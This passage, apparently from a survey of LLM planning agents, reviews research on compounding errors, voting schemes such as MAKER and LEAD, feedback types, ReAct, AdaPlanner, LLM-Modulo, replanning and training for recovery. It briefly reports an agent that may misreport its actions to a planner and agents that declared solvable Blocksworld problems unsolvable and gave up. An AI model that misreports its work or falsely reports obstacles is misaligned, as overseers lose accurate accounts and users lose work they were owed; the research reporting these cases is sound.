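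Reasoning also let models do far more in one turn. GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, which corresponds to a constant error rate of about one in 10,000 per addition.

Simpler remedies were less reliable. Self-conditioning persisted when other models wrote out their steps. Asking models to recheck their totals helped the Gemma 3 models at first, but the extra text soon filled the context window. Deleting older turns worked well, but only because the latest total contains everything the model needs.

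The experiment may overstate the problem for agents that receive feedback, because the altered record did not mark wrong answers as wrong, whereas an agent's record often contains an error message right after a mistake. Sinha and colleagues also examined failed runs from three agent benchmarks and estimate that between 20% and 48% of the failures in each resembled self-conditioning. This evidence is weaker than the experiment because they judged the cases by hand and an agent can get stuck in a loop for other reasons.

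### A million steps without an error

If a record of past errors causes new ones, one remedy is to give the model no record. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) did this in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* for Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Their system, MAKER, calls a language model separately at least three times for every move. Each call contains the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. The model answers with one move and the resulting position.

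MAKER completed the puzzle without error using GPT-4.1 mini, a fairly small model without special training in reasoning. The prompt contains the strategy, so the run tested whether MAKER could carry out a known method, not whether it could find a plan.

Models that write the whole solution in one answer succeed reliably only up to five or six disks. When the task was split into separate calls, the error rate per move hardly changed as the number of disks grew. But Meyerson and colleagues found that about one in a thousand of these shorter answers was wrong. At that rate, a run of a million moves would contain about a thousand errors, and the chance of avoiding all of them would be practically zero.

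Voting made up the difference. MAKER asks for the same move repeatedly until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. If each vote is wrong with probability e and all wrong votes agree with one another, which is the worst case, the correct answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + (e/(1 − e))^k).

This is again a random walk, with the lead moving up or down by one at each vote. For an error rate of one in a thousand, the formula gives these results for the whole puzzle:

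| Lead required | Chance of a wrong move at each step | Chance of a million correct moves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (a single answer) | 1 in 1,000 | practically zero |
| 2 | about 1 in a million | 35% |
| 3 | about 1 in a billion | 99.9% |

MAKER used a lead of three votes. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so voting remains practical on very long tasks. Voting also depends on splitting the task into small steps, because two answers that each contain hundreds of moves will rarely match exactly. The compute needed to reach agreement rises exponentially with the number of moves per answer.

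The formula requires errors to be independent from one vote to the next. Meyerson and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 mini twice on each of 10,000 randomly chosen moves and found none that it got wrong both times. In the full puzzle, however, the model repeatedly got some moves wrong. One move took 18 votes because the model kept reading a stack of disks upside down.

MAKER therefore also discards suspicious answers. It rejects those longer than 750 tokens, since the error rate rises to about 10% beyond roughly 700 tokens. It also rejects badly formatted answers, including those whose position does not contain each of the 20 disks exactly once. These filters had little effect on the average error rate, but they reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong.

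Sinha and colleagues, by contrast, found that majority voting barely improved their running totals. A likely reason is that every vote was based on the same long record, including its mistakes, while each vote in MAKER is based only on the current position.

### Hard steps in Checkers Jumping

Voting fails if the model makes the same mistake most of the time. Suppose that one step goes wrong in 60% of answers. By the formula above, a required lead of three votes gives the correct answer a 23% chance of winning, and a required lead of ten lowers that chance to less than 2%. A single step like this can ruin a long task even if the model gets every other step right.

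In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found such steps in Checkers Jumping, another of the puzzles used by Shojaee and colleagues. Red and blue checkers sit at opposite ends of a single row, with one empty cell between the two groups, and the colours must swap places by sliding and jumping. With 12 checkers of each colour, this takes 168 moves. As in MAKER, the prompt contains the strategy, and the model writes both the move and the new board.

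In Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, the reasoning model o4-mini had an error rate of at most 8% at every step. In Checkers Jumping, it made almost no errors on most steps, but with 12 or more checkers per colour, it got a few steps wrong more than half the time. Different models had trouble with largely different steps.

Pushkin and Abbé describe a "no-recovery bottleneck". If each call receives only the current board, it cannot detect an earlier call's mistake, so an accepted error is permanent.

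The paper's own method, also called LEAD, starts by generating several independent answers for the next step and accepts the answer if they all agree. If they disagree, the model writes out eight steps at a time, starting both from the current board and from the one before it. LEAD discards any sequence that contradicts a step it has already accepted. It then counts each remaining sequence's prediction for the disputed step as a vote, until one prediction is three votes ahead.

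This works because a step can be easier to get right from a different starting point. With 15 checkers per colour, GPT-5.2 got its hardest step right half the time when its answer began at that step, and every time when its answer began two steps earlier.

The table gives the share of complete solutions by o4-mini in 50 runs:

| Method | 11 per colour | 12 per colour | 13 per colour |
|---|---|---|---|
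| One call per step | 14% | 0% | 0% |
| One call per step, with voting | 76% | 16% | 0% |
| LEAD | 100% | 56% | 76% |

Length alone does not explain these failures. With one call per step and voting, GPT-5.2 solved 96% of puzzles with 16 checkers per colour but none of those with 15. The 15-checker puzzles included steps that it usually got wrong.

Splitting the task generally worked better than asking for the whole solution in one answer. GPT-5.2 was an exception on larger puzzles, where it did better when it could choose how many steps to write before starting again from the new board.

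LEAD's further improvement came from checking. With 13 checkers per colour, o4-mini's success rate fell from 76% to 28% when Pushkin and Abbé removed the lookahead, and to zero when they stopped combining predictions from different starting points. With 12 checkers per colour, checking took about 5.6 million tokens per solution, compared with 1.3 million for simple voting.

In both MAKER and LEAD, the model wrote every new position itself and received no feedback from a simulator. Neither system corrects an error after accepting it, so the formula for fatal errors, (1 − e)^n, applies to both. They succeed by making e very small before each step becomes final, whereas an agent that repairs its mistakes can succeed with a much larger e.

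Feedback would also have helped with the hard steps in Checkers Jumping, where most of o4-mini's errors were in writing out the new board rather than choosing the move. It typically left one checker out of a long row of the same colour. A simple count of the cells, like MAKER's check on the disks, would have exposed that mistake. An agent with a real board would not have to write out the new position, because it could look at the board after each move.

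## Kinds of feedback and how agents use them

Some agents have the advantage of seeing the whole board after every move, but many learn only that an action failed, and some get no feedback until the task is over. The kind of feedback determines which mistakes an agent can find, and the procedure that connects the model to its task determines what the agent can do about them.

### One mistake and seven kinds of feedback

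Take again the faulty plan for the three-block tower, which puts A on B too early. In full, it reads:

1. Unstack C from A.
2. Put down C.
3. Pick up A.
4. Stack A on B.
5. Pick up B.
6. Stack B on C.

The plan goes wrong at step 3, but the rules allow steps 3 and 4, and the first impossible action is step 5.

| Feedback | What the agent receives | What it can learn | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
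| New state | After step 4: A on B, B and C on the table, hand empty | Where every block is | That step 4 was a mistake |
| Bare refusal | At step 5: "not allowed" | Step 5 is impossible | Why it is impossible |
| Reason for refusal | At step 5: "B is not clear" | Something has to come off B | That the trouble began at step 3 |
| Validator's report on the plan | Before any action: step 5 needs B to be clear | The plan fails, while every step can still change | Anything missing from the description of the world |
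| Test result | At the end: "B is not on C" | The goal is not reached | Which step caused it |
| Distance to the goal | After step 4: one of two goal conditions holds | Whether that number went up or down | That the number can mislead |
| The model's own critique | A comment by the model on its plan | Errors that the model can recognise | All its other errors, and all events in the world |

The validator's report is the only outside feedback here that arrives before the hand has moved a block. An agent that receives it can still write the correct six-action plan, while one that discovers the mistake at step 5 must first undo some of its work. According to *Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models to Construct and Utilize World Models* (2023), VAL can report an unmet precondition, an unmet goal condition or an invalid parameter, and software then turns the report into an English sentence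 for the model. But VAL checks the plan only against the PDDL description, so if the description puts C in the wrong place, VAL will approve a plan that fails.

A measure of distance to the goal can improve while the agent gets further away. After step 2, neither goal condition holds and the goal is four actions away. After step 4, A is on B, so one condition holds, but the goal is now six actions away. An agent that tries to keep the number of satisfied conditions from falling will not take A off B, which it must do to reach the goal.

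Tests have a different gap, since they miss errors they don't check for. A test that checks only whether A is on B would pass after step 4. *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop* (Ray and Goyal, 2026) reports this problem in an experiment with 15 small programming tasks. The model could see the result of one test per task, but the full set of tests was hidden. Its first answer always passed the visible test, so it never received feedback, although one of the 15 programs failed the hidden tests.

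Even a report of the new state may be false if another language model writes it. *The Curious Case of Planning for Unreliable Agents* (Daneshi, Patra and colleagues, 2026) considers a planning program that assigns tasks such as booking a flight or hotel to language-model agents. An agent may misreport what it did, and then nothing prompts the planner to make a new plan.

The model's own critique needs no outside information at all, which is also its weakness. A model that overlooks the effect of step 4 on B when it writes the plan may overlook it again when it checks the plan. (Whether such critique does more than a fresh attempt would is a separate question.)

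### How much detail helps

Early experiments found that more detailed feedback helped models repair plans only slightly. In *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (2023), a model attempted 50 Blocksworld problems and could try again after VAL checked its plans. It solved 37 when the feedback was only "valid" or "invalid", 43 when it also included the first error, and 43 when it included all errors. With so few problems, a difference of six could be due to chance. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (2024) likewise concludes, from tests on planning and two kinds of puzzle, that the content of a critique matters less than earlier work had claimed.

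Ray and Goyal's main experiment shows that one particular detail can matter a great deal. They used 50 small text adventures in which the player has to complete a quest of two steps. The model wrote a plan of up to four commands, and a program ran it from the beginning of the game. If the plan failed, the model received feedback and tried again, up to four attempts in total. The table gives the number of games won:

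| Feedback after a failed plan | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| The game's own error message | 14 of 50 | 8 of 50 |
| Position and text of the rejected command | 18 of 50 | 9 of 50 |
| The same, plus a list of allowed commands, in labelled fields | 36 of 50 | 29 of 50 |
| The same information in ordinary prose | 35 of 50 | 29 of 50 |

Almost all of the improvement came from the list of allowed commands. In a subset of 15 games, neither model won more games with eight attempts than with four when it received the plain error message without the list.

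In one game, the model planned to go east, open a chest and take a spork. The chest was already open, so the game rejected the second command. The list of up to 12 allowed commands included "take spork from type 4 chest", and the model won on its next attempt with that command. The list therefore left the model less planning to do, since it had to choose among at most 12 commands instead of all possible sentences. In Blocksworld the model already has the rules and can work out the allowed actions from the state, which may be why more detailed feedback made so little difference there. Both models in Ray and Goyal's experiment were small by current standards, and stronger ones may need less help.

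### ReAct

The simplest loop lets the model choose again after every action. Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, gave this loop its best-known form, in which the model can also write down its reasoning between actions:

1. The model receives the task, a few worked examples and the record of everything so far.
2. It writes a thought, such as "A has to come off B before I can move B".
3. It writes an action.
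4. The environment carries out the action and returns an observation.
5. The thought, the action and the observation go into the record, and the loop starts again.

A thought only changes the record on which the model bases its next action. It has no effect on the world and brings no feedback. In tasks with many actions, the timing of thoughts is left to the model.

In the block example, a ReAct agent sees the new state after step 4. It may notice that B is no longer clear and take A off without waiting for a refusal. But it may also miss this, since each observation describes the world without marking anything as wrong.

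The thoughts raised the success rate by about two percentage points in two experiments where the model could search Wikipedia. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, success rose from 25.7% without thoughts to 27.4% with them. On Fever, where the model judges whether a claim is true, it rose from 58.9% to 60.9%. Yao and colleagues also read 50 failed runs on HotpotQA. In 47% of them the model had reasoned badly, often by repeating its previous thought and action over and over. In another 23% a search had returned nothing useful, and the model had trouble recovering.

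*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes that ReAct works because the agent writes thoughts between actions. In AlfWorld, a simulated household described in text, it attributes ReAct's success mainly to worked examples that closely resemble the task. Small changes to the examples, such as replacing words with synonyms, lowered performance. Because this criticism concerns the thoughts and the examples, it does not imply that an agent would do as well without observations.

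### Replanning on failure

Calling the model after every action is expensive. The alternative is to keep a plan for as long as it works:

1. The model writes a complete plan.
2. An executor carries out one action after another until one fails or the plan ends.
3. If an action fails, the model receives the current state, the old plan and the point of failure, and writes a new plan from there.
4. The executor carries on with the new plan, until the agent reaches the goal or uses up its budget.

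With the faulty block plan, this agent makes the first four moves, is refused at step 5 and writes a new plan of six actions. It needs two model calls, whereas a ReAct agent making the same moves would need eleven. This agent's weakness is that a plan can go wrong without any action failing, as when the hand dropped B beside C in the earlier example.

*AdaPlanner* (Sun, Zhuang and colleagues, 2023) reduces this problem by adding predictions to the plan. The model writes the plan as a short Python program divided into subgoals, each ending with a check of what should be true at that point.

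1. The program runs until it reaches a check.
2. If the check succeeds, the program continues. Where a later action needs a detail from an observation, the program asks the model to extract it. Sun and colleagues call this in-plan refinement.
3. If the check fails, the program stops. The model receives an error message with the agent's location, the object it is holding and its last three actions, and rewrites the entire plan. This is out-of-plan refinement.
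4. The model also chooses the subgoal from which to resume, so the agent does not have to start again.

In one example of in-plan refinement, the agent has to put clean lettuce on a dining table. It sees a countertop with a knife, a lettuce, a saltshaker and a soap bottle, and the model extracts the name "lettuce 1" for use in the next action. In another run, the agent tries to clean the lettuce while standing by a toilet with empty hands. The check fails, and the new plan has the agent pick up the lettuce and go to the sink before cleaning it.

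These checks resemble the kernels Shakey's execution monitor used, except that the model that wrote the plan also writes the checks, so any condition it omits goes unchecked.

On 134 household tasks in AlfWorld, AdaPlanner succeeded 80.6% of the time with GPT-3.5, compared with 47.8% for ReAct. When Sun and colleagues replaced AdaPlanner's Python programs with ordinary language, its success rate fell to 46%. Without code, revising the whole plan was no better than ReAct, so AdaPlanner's lead is weak evidence that revising whole plans helps by itself.

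The system built by Daneshi and colleagues retries an action that fails to execute, but replans when an action succeeds and conflicts with the plan. For example, a booking agent might reserve a flight that does not fit the rest of the schedule. A monitoring program checks for such conflicts after each booking, updates the description of the world and calls the planner for a new plan.

### LLM-Modulo

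The loops so far correct mistakes after the agent has acted. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, propose a loop that repairs the plan beforehand. Their starting point is that language models cannot reliably plan or check plans, but are good at suggesting candidates. In the framework, which they call LLM-Modulo, the checking is the job of separate programs:

1. The model writes a complete plan.
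2. A group of critics examines it. "Hard" critics, such as VAL, check correctness, while "soft" critics check matters such as style and may themselves be language models.
3. If all the hard critics accept the plan, the system returns it.
4. Otherwise a controller combines the criticisms into a new prompt, and the model writes another plan.

A critic's feedback ranges from "No, try again" to a complete list of errors, and some critics also suggest a correction. In the block example, VAL would reject the plan because step 5 comes while C is still on A. Failed attempts don't change the world, so even a plan that would lead to a dead end does no damage.

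A sound critic accepts only plans that are correct according to its description of the world, but the model still has to propose such a plan. In experiments first published in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), VAL's feedback raised the success rate in Blocksworld to 82% within 15 rounds. At the time, GPT-4 solved about a third of such problems in one pass. Feedback also raised the success rate for package delivery to 70%. In the version of Blocksworld with disguised names, the rate reached only about 10%, because the model rarely produced a plausible plan for VAL to correct.

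The framework also works with less formal problems. Kambhampati and colleagues tried it on a travel-planning benchmark, with critics that checked rules such as the budget. Within ten rounds, success rates were about six times those of the baselines, though the best earlier method with GPT-3.5 Turbo had solved only 0.7% of the problems.

LLM-Modulo raises the share of tasks with a valid plan before execution, but the plan is still fixed. If the hand slips during execution, the plan would fail as easily as one written in one pass. To handle such events, an agent has to combine the checking loop with observation during execution. Someone also has to supply the critics, which is easy in Blocksworld and much harder for a task such as negotiating a contract.

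### How often to replan

The robot experiment by Wang and colleagues tested two choices that any replanning agent has to make. The first is the control horizon, which sets how often the agent replans. The second is whether to warm-start the model by showing it the previous plan and a record of which actions succeeded when it writes a new plan.

The robot arm could pick up an object and place it at given coordinates. The first task was to pack coloured boxes into a basket, and the second was to do the same with household objects. The third was to put fruit on a plate and everything else in the basket, and the fourth was to prepare a fruit salad for somebody who dislikes sour fruit. Each task had rules, such as packing the blue box only after the red and brown ones. Wang and colleagues ran GPT-4.1-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick from 50 random starting arrangements per task and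 discarded runs in which the software that moves the arm malfunctioned.

Across the 12 combinations of task and model, replanning after a failure raised the share of runs with every object in the right place from 42% to 64% on average. Success on the whole task, which also required the robot to obey the rules, rose by only about 15 points. The table gives the rate of complete success, averaged over the three models from the published results:

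| Task | No replanning | On failure | Twice as often | Every two actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes | 46% | 59% | 66% | 64% |
| Household objects | 35% | 52% | 62% | 73% |
| Fruit and other objects | 11% | 40% | 46% | 56% |
| Fruit salad | 9% | 12% | 26% | 29% |
| All four | 25% | 40% | 50% | 55% |

("Twice as often" means that the agent replanned halfway through the task's usual number of steps as well as after failures.)

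Wang and colleagues conclude that a shorter horizon is not clearly better. Replanning every two actions had the highest rate of complete success in 10 of the 12 combinations, but only two of these results were statistically significant. The 12 results together suggest a stronger benefit than the individual tests do. If the three horizons were equally good, the shortest would come first in 10 or more of the 12 less than one time in a thousand.

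But the agents with shorter horizons were also allowed more calls to the model. An agent that replanned only on failure could make two calls, one that replanned halfway could make four, and one that replanned every two actions could make as many as the task had steps. The experiment therefore cannot separate the value of fresher information from the value of extra attempts.

Frequent replanning can also do harm. With the boxes, Llama 4 Maverick put every object in the right place in 86% of runs without replanning and in 96% when it replanned on failure. When it replanned every two actions, the rate fell to 33%. A new plan can correct a mistake, but it can also replace a working plan with a worse one.

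The rule-following results fit the classification of feedback above. An arm that places a box where another one already stands gets a failure report. An arm that places the blue box too early gets none, because nothing physically prevents the move. This is probably one reason a single chance to replan did not improve rule-following. With more chances, the results depended on the model. On the fruit salad, Gemini 2.5 Flash followed the rules in 28% of runs when it replanned on failure and in 74% when it replanned every two actions. GPT-4.1-mini only went from 14% to 22%.

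Warm-starting had the clearest effect. Wang and colleagues compared agents with and without it in 24 settings, using the two shorter horizons. Agents with warm-starting achieved complete success more often in 21 of them, by 28.2 percentage points on average, and 13 of these differences were statistically significant. Some agents without it failed every time. Wang and colleagues explain that without warm-starting, each new plan is an independent attempt, and many such attempts are less likely to all fit together as the task gets longer.

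Agents that saw their previous plan tended to stick to it. They were less likely to introduce new violations of the rules, but in 16 of the 24 settings they were also less likely to remove old ones. The comparison doesn't show which part of the information helped, because the agents without warm-starting saw neither the previous plan nor the record of failed actions.

### Training models to recover

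Language models learn mostly from finished texts and correct solutions, which contain few examples of someone noticing and fixing a mistake. *When to Intervene?* (2026) examines how often agents recover without outside help, using 727 records of runs that contained errors. Agents completed 60.0% of tasks when they recovered from every error, 20.6% when they recovered from none, and 18.0% when they recovered from only some. Partial recovery was on average no better than none, as one would expect if a single remaining error is enough to ruin a task. Recovery may not have caused the higher success rate, because errors in easy tasks are probably easier to fix. Agents that had already recovered from one error recovered from 76.0% of later errors of the same type, but only 47.5% of later errors of a different type.

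Several research groups now train models directly to recover from mistakes. Beresnev and colleagues first train a model on correct solutions, then let it explore while a checker marks the branches that fail. They use these failed branches to build backtracking examples for further training. On simplified four-by-four Sudoku puzzles, their method raised the share solved to 82%, from 65% with training on correct solutions alone.

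In that experiment, the model could repeat a mistake after the software deleted the failed branch from the record. A short note explaining the failure prevented some of these repetitions and improved the results. Long records full of errors can also cause new errors, so agents may do better with a brief summary of failures than with a full record or none at all. Learning to go back is also a separate skill from learning to continue. When Beresnev and colleagues trained the model on the failed branches three times instead of once, it chose better points to return to but usually solved fewer puzzles.

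*ReTerm* (2026) describes how to collect recovery examples for agents that type commands into a computer terminal. The developers run a model on many tasks and save the exact state of the computer whenever the model fails. They then restore each state and let a stronger model finish the job. After filtering, about 10,000 of these recoveries remain for training. The model in training is given its own failed attempt but learns to reproduce only the stronger model's part, so it does not learn to imitate the failure.

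Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and receives a reward for success, also improves recovery. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) compared a model before and after such training by having both versions continue from the same 191 points at which a call to a software tool had just failed. The model corrected the call in its next action 27.2% of the time before training and 41.4% after. *Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO* (2026) argues that ordinary reinforcement learning makes poor use of failures because it reduces each one to a low reward. Its method adds an explanation of the error to a failed attempt and lets the model try several ways to continue. This raised the recovery rate of Qwen3-8B, a small model, by 5.7 percentage points and its overall accuracy from 42.75% to 46.75%.

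*Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), a study of agents that operate ordinary computer programs, provides the most direct evidence that recovery examples teach something extra. Training a model on 8,577 recoveries raised the share of tasks it completed at least once in three attempts from 9.2% to 24.5%. These tasks started without existing errors. Training on the same amount of text from successful runs of the same kind helped much less. The model trained on recoveries still had difficulty with errors it inherited late, after their effects had spread to later steps.

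Most of this work uses small models and tasks in which a program can verify success. *Replan for Error Recovery* (2026), which trains robot planners, lists further restrictions: a model with only two billion parameters, a handful of actions, a few types of error and a single simulator for training. Even so, the trained planner also recovered better from errors in other simulators and on real robots.

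## The same tasks with and without feedback

To measure how far a one-pass test underestimates an agent, researchers have to give the same model the same tasks with and without feedback. Several groups have done this, and their results range from very large gains with feedback to losses. Much of the variation comes from experimental design, especially what the feedback contained and how many attempts the model could make without it.

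### GPT-4o in 13 planning domains

Stein, Fišer and colleagues (2023) ran the broadest comparison in *Automating the Generation of Prompts for LLM-based Action Choice in PDDL Planning*. The results below come from the 2025 version, which tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. They could test many more domains than PlanBench because they had a language model translate the PDDL files into English, whereas people had to write PlanBench's wording for each domain by hand. Their main set has 13 domains with 20 problems each, mostly small ones with shortest plans of 3 to 20 actions.

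GPT-4o attempted every problem in four ways:

1. It wrote the whole plan in one answer.
2. It wrote the whole plan in one answer, with a thought between the actions.
3. It chose one action at a time and received a reply from a simulator after each.
4. It did the same with a thought before each action, as in ReAct.

When an action was possible, the simulator confirmed it in a sentence. Otherwise it named the unmet precondition, for example that a truck could not leave a place because it was not there. The agent could also ask for a description of the current state. The run ended when the agent reached the goal, or after it had taken twice as many steps as a plan produced by a fast conventional planner.

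The table gives the number of problems solved, averaged over five runs, for some of the domains and for all 13:

| Domain | Plan | Plan with thoughts | Acting | Acting with thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 13 | 15 | 17 | 18 |
| Logistics (package delivery) | 5 | 10 | 16 | 19 |
| Rovers | 0 | 0 | 18 | 18 |
| Depot | 0 | 5 | 5 | 13 |
| Beluga | 4 | 4 | 8 | 9 |
| Floortile | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
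| All 13 domains (of 260) | 100 | 125 | 174 | 194 |

Acting step by step added 74 problems without thoughts and 69 with them. Thoughts added only 25 problems to the plans and 20 to the acting version. Trial and error explains little of the gain, because an agent that chose at random among the allowed actions solved only 13 problems. (The conventional planner solved all 260.)

The largest change was in Rovers, where no one-pass plan worked but the agent solved 18 of the 20 problems, even without writing thoughts. This suggests that the plans failed because of errors the agent could correct after an action was refused, such as an omitted step. Feedback also roughly doubled the score on Beluga, whose problems appeared only after GPT-4o's training. The gain therefore does not seem to require familiar problems, though 20 problems is a small sample.

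On 80 larger problems from four of the domains, GPT-4o solved 29 with plain plans and 17 when it wrote thoughts between the actions. As an agent, it solved 55 without thoughts and 66 with them. Thoughts made the long plans worse, possibly because they contain the model's own predictions of the state, and a wrong prediction can mislead the model for the rest of the plan. An agent may discover the mistake the next time an action is refused.

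Stein and colleagues also tested the two versions with thoughts on 675 problems from planning competitions. The plans solved 66 (10%) and the agent solved 179 (27%). Most of the improvement came from ten groups of problems, where the number solved rose from 62 to 161 out of 193. On the remaining 482 problems it rose only from 4 to 18. The plan score did not reliably indicate how much feedback would help. In package delivery, for example, plans solved 1 of 29 problems and the agent solved 28, while in some other groups both solved almost none.

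Feedback made no difference when Stein and colleagues replaced the names in Blocksworld with labels such as "action1" and "predicate3". GPT-4o solved no tasks with plain plans or by acting without thoughts. The reasons given for refusing an action presumably used the same labels, so they gave GPT-4o little it could use. Stein and colleagues did not report results with thoughts for this version.

All of these numbers are now out of date. GPT-4o solved none of the 20 small Rovers problems in one pass, while Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 16 of 45 much harder ones in the test by Corrêa and colleagues. Better models have narrowed the gap without any outside feedback.

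### A simulated kitchen

*Robotouille* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Leong and colleagues, 2025) tested models by having them prepare sandwiches, burgers and soups in a simulated kitchen. The benchmark has three sets of ten recipes, and each recipe comes with ten randomly arranged kitchens. The tests used only the two sets for a single cook. In the synchronous set, any meat is already cooked and nothing takes time. In the asynchronous set, meat has to cook and water has to boil, so an efficient cook does other work in the meantime. The shortest solutions take between 10 and 82 actions.

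The models wrote a plan directly, wrote a plan with reasoning before each action, or acted step by step with reasoning. The step-by-step agent saw the complete new state and a list of allowed actions at each step. If it still chose an impossible action, it received a refusal with no reason. To save money, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues showed it only its last thought and action instead of the full history. Every method had to reach the goal within 1.5 times the minimum number of steps.

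The table gives success rates in percent, each from 100 runs:

| Model | No delays: plan | No delays: plan with reasoning | No delays: acting | Delays: plan | Delays: plan with reasoning | Delays: acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4 | 14 | 47 | 1 | 1 | 11 |
| GPT-4o mini | 4 | 10 | 11 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0 | 13 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

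Only GPT-4o, the strongest of the four models, clearly benefited from feedback. All four are now obsolete. Gemini 1.5 Flash did worse as an agent because it tried to prepare the dish from the worked example instead of the one requested. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues suspect that the long example in the prompt caused this mistake. If so, its worse performance came from the format of the test rather than the feedback.

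Feedback helped GPT-4o more by preventing mistakes than by letting it repair them. In the set without delays, 26 of its 47 successful runs with feedback (55.3%) used the minimum number of steps, and the other 21 included detours. One-pass plans with reasoning succeeded in only 14 runs altogether. The agent probably made fewer errors with feedback because it could read the current state and the allowed actions instead of working them out.

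GPT-4o was much worse at recovering from mistakes. In the set without delays, 87% of its failed runs ended with more than half of the shortest route still to go, and 45% ended further from the goal than they began, so a higher limit on steps would probably have rescued few of them. In the set with delays, failed runs repeated the same changes of state more often, and the most common cause of failure was the rule that a station, such as a stove or cutting board, may hold only one item. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues explained the rules in more detail for three of the recipes, these failures fell from eight to four. Success rose from 30% to 40%, which was not a statistically significant increase. It didn't rise further partly because the agent more often assumed that any meat on a stove was already cooked.

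Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues suggest that the agent "acts in an open-loop manner" after a mistake because its one worked example contained no mistakes. As evidence, they say success depended on how closely a recipe resembled the example, which included stacking cheese. The agent succeeded in 60% of runs with a cheeseburger and 40% with a simpler hamburger. With ten runs per recipe, this difference of two runs could easily be chance. They did not test an example that showed recovery from a mistake, so their explanation remains a conjecture.

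### Blocksworld with retries

*Agentic LLM Planning via Step-Wise PDDL Simulation* (Göbel, Lorang and colleagues, 2026) found hardly any gain from feedback. The paper tested Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, on 102 Blocksworld problems from planning competitions, with a three-minute limit per problem.

In the step-by-step version, the model operated PyPDDLEngine, a simulator built for the study. The model could carry out an action, see the new state and whether the goal held, ask for a list of allowed actions, or go back to the start. In the direct version, the model wrote a complete plan and a validator checked it. If the plan was invalid, the model tried again without being told what was wrong, until it succeeded or time ran out.

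| Result | Direct | Step by step |
|---|---|---|
| Solved | 65 (63.7%) | 68 (66.7%) |
| Ran out of time | 37 | 28 |
| Gave up | 0 | 6 |
| Tokens per solved problem | 44,705 | 254,796 |

Göbel and colleagues ran each version once per problem, and the step-by-step version solved three more problems than the direct version. The direct version solved at least four problems that the step-by-step version did not, so the step-by-step version must have solved at least seven that the direct version did not. If the two methods were equally good, a difference of three or more would still arise by chance over half the time. The difference in token use is much clearer, since the step-by-step version used 5.7 times as many tokens per solved problem.

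The direct version could retry, so its 63.7% is not a one-pass score. Göbel and colleagues report that it needed a median of two attempts on the 65 problems it solved. It therefore solved at most 32 of them on the first attempt, for a one-pass score of at most 31%. The step-by-step agent scored at least twice that. Resampling with a validator almost matched the agent while using far fewer tokens.

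The agent gave up on six problems, declaring them unsolvable and stopping early. The direct version solved four of them. It could not make this mistake because it had to keep trying until time ran out. Of the ten problems numbered 80 to 90, the step-by-step version solved two and the direct version solved five. Two of the agent's failures in this group were problems that it gave up on and the direct version solved.

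The three-minute limit may also have hurt the agent on long problems. Its longest reported success, a plan of 186 actions, took around two minutes, which suggests that it could take roughly 250 to 300 actions in three minutes, including resets and wrong turns. The direct version could write an entire plan in one answer and try again, and it made a median of 15 attempts on the problems it failed.

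A stronger model made similar misjudgements. Jobs, Vieira da Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark for Planning and Control with Large Language Model Agents*, gave 50 Blocksworld scenarios to an agent based on o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. The agent could have a plan checked before carrying it out, and the checker explained the first error. The agent recognised all ten impossible scenarios, but it also declared some solvable ones impossible. It solved 60% to 80% of the scenarios in each of the four solvable categories. The study did not test the agent without feedback, so these rates do not show how much feedback helped. In the easiest category, the agent needed only 1.1 planning attempts on average, so the checker had little to correct.

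### Tower of Hanoi one move at a time

In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, Su, Marques and colleagues (2025) found that feedback made performance worse. Shojaee and colleagues had observed that models fail at Tower of Hanoi, and Su and colleagues wanted to know whether this happens because the models lose track of the disks. They gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 puzzles with up to eight disks. In the baseline, a model wrote the complete solution in one answer. In the interactive version, it moved one disk at a time by calling a tool, which blocked illegal moves and returned the new position. The model also saw all its earlier moves.

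The models failed at smaller puzzle sizes in the interactive version than in the baseline. They often looped, returning to earlier positions and repeating the moves they had made from there. With eight disks, they reused an earlier continuation about 40% of the time.

Su and colleagues also compared the models' moves with those of a perfect player and one that moves at random. As the number of disks grew, the models' moves differed more from both. The models were evidently following patterns that did not lead to the goal, rather than moving at random.

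In a deterministic puzzle, an agent that always makes the same move in the same position gets stuck in such a loop forever once it returns to an earlier position. The earlier calculation of success rates assumed independent errors, which rules out these loops. Tower of Hanoi has no dead ends, since every move can be reversed, but an agent that repeats its choices can still fail.

The feedback in this experiment gave little help in choosing the next move. Unless all the disks are on one peg, exactly three moves are legal, and a legal move is accepted even if it is wrong. The correct first move depends on the number of disks. With three disks, as in the prompt's example, the smallest disk must go to the target peg, while with eight it must go to the spare peg. Both moves are legal, and the new position does not show which was right. Visible progress also comes late, because on the shortest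 route with eight disks, no disk reaches its final place until the largest disk makes its only move, on move 128 of 255.

Su and colleagues did not repeat their runs, published the success rates only as graphs, and used only one kind of puzzle. They tested the reasoning versions of the models only in one pass, so the experiment does not show how a reasoning model would use this kind of feedback. In one pass, the reasoning versions did better than the ordinary ones but also failed on larger puzzles.

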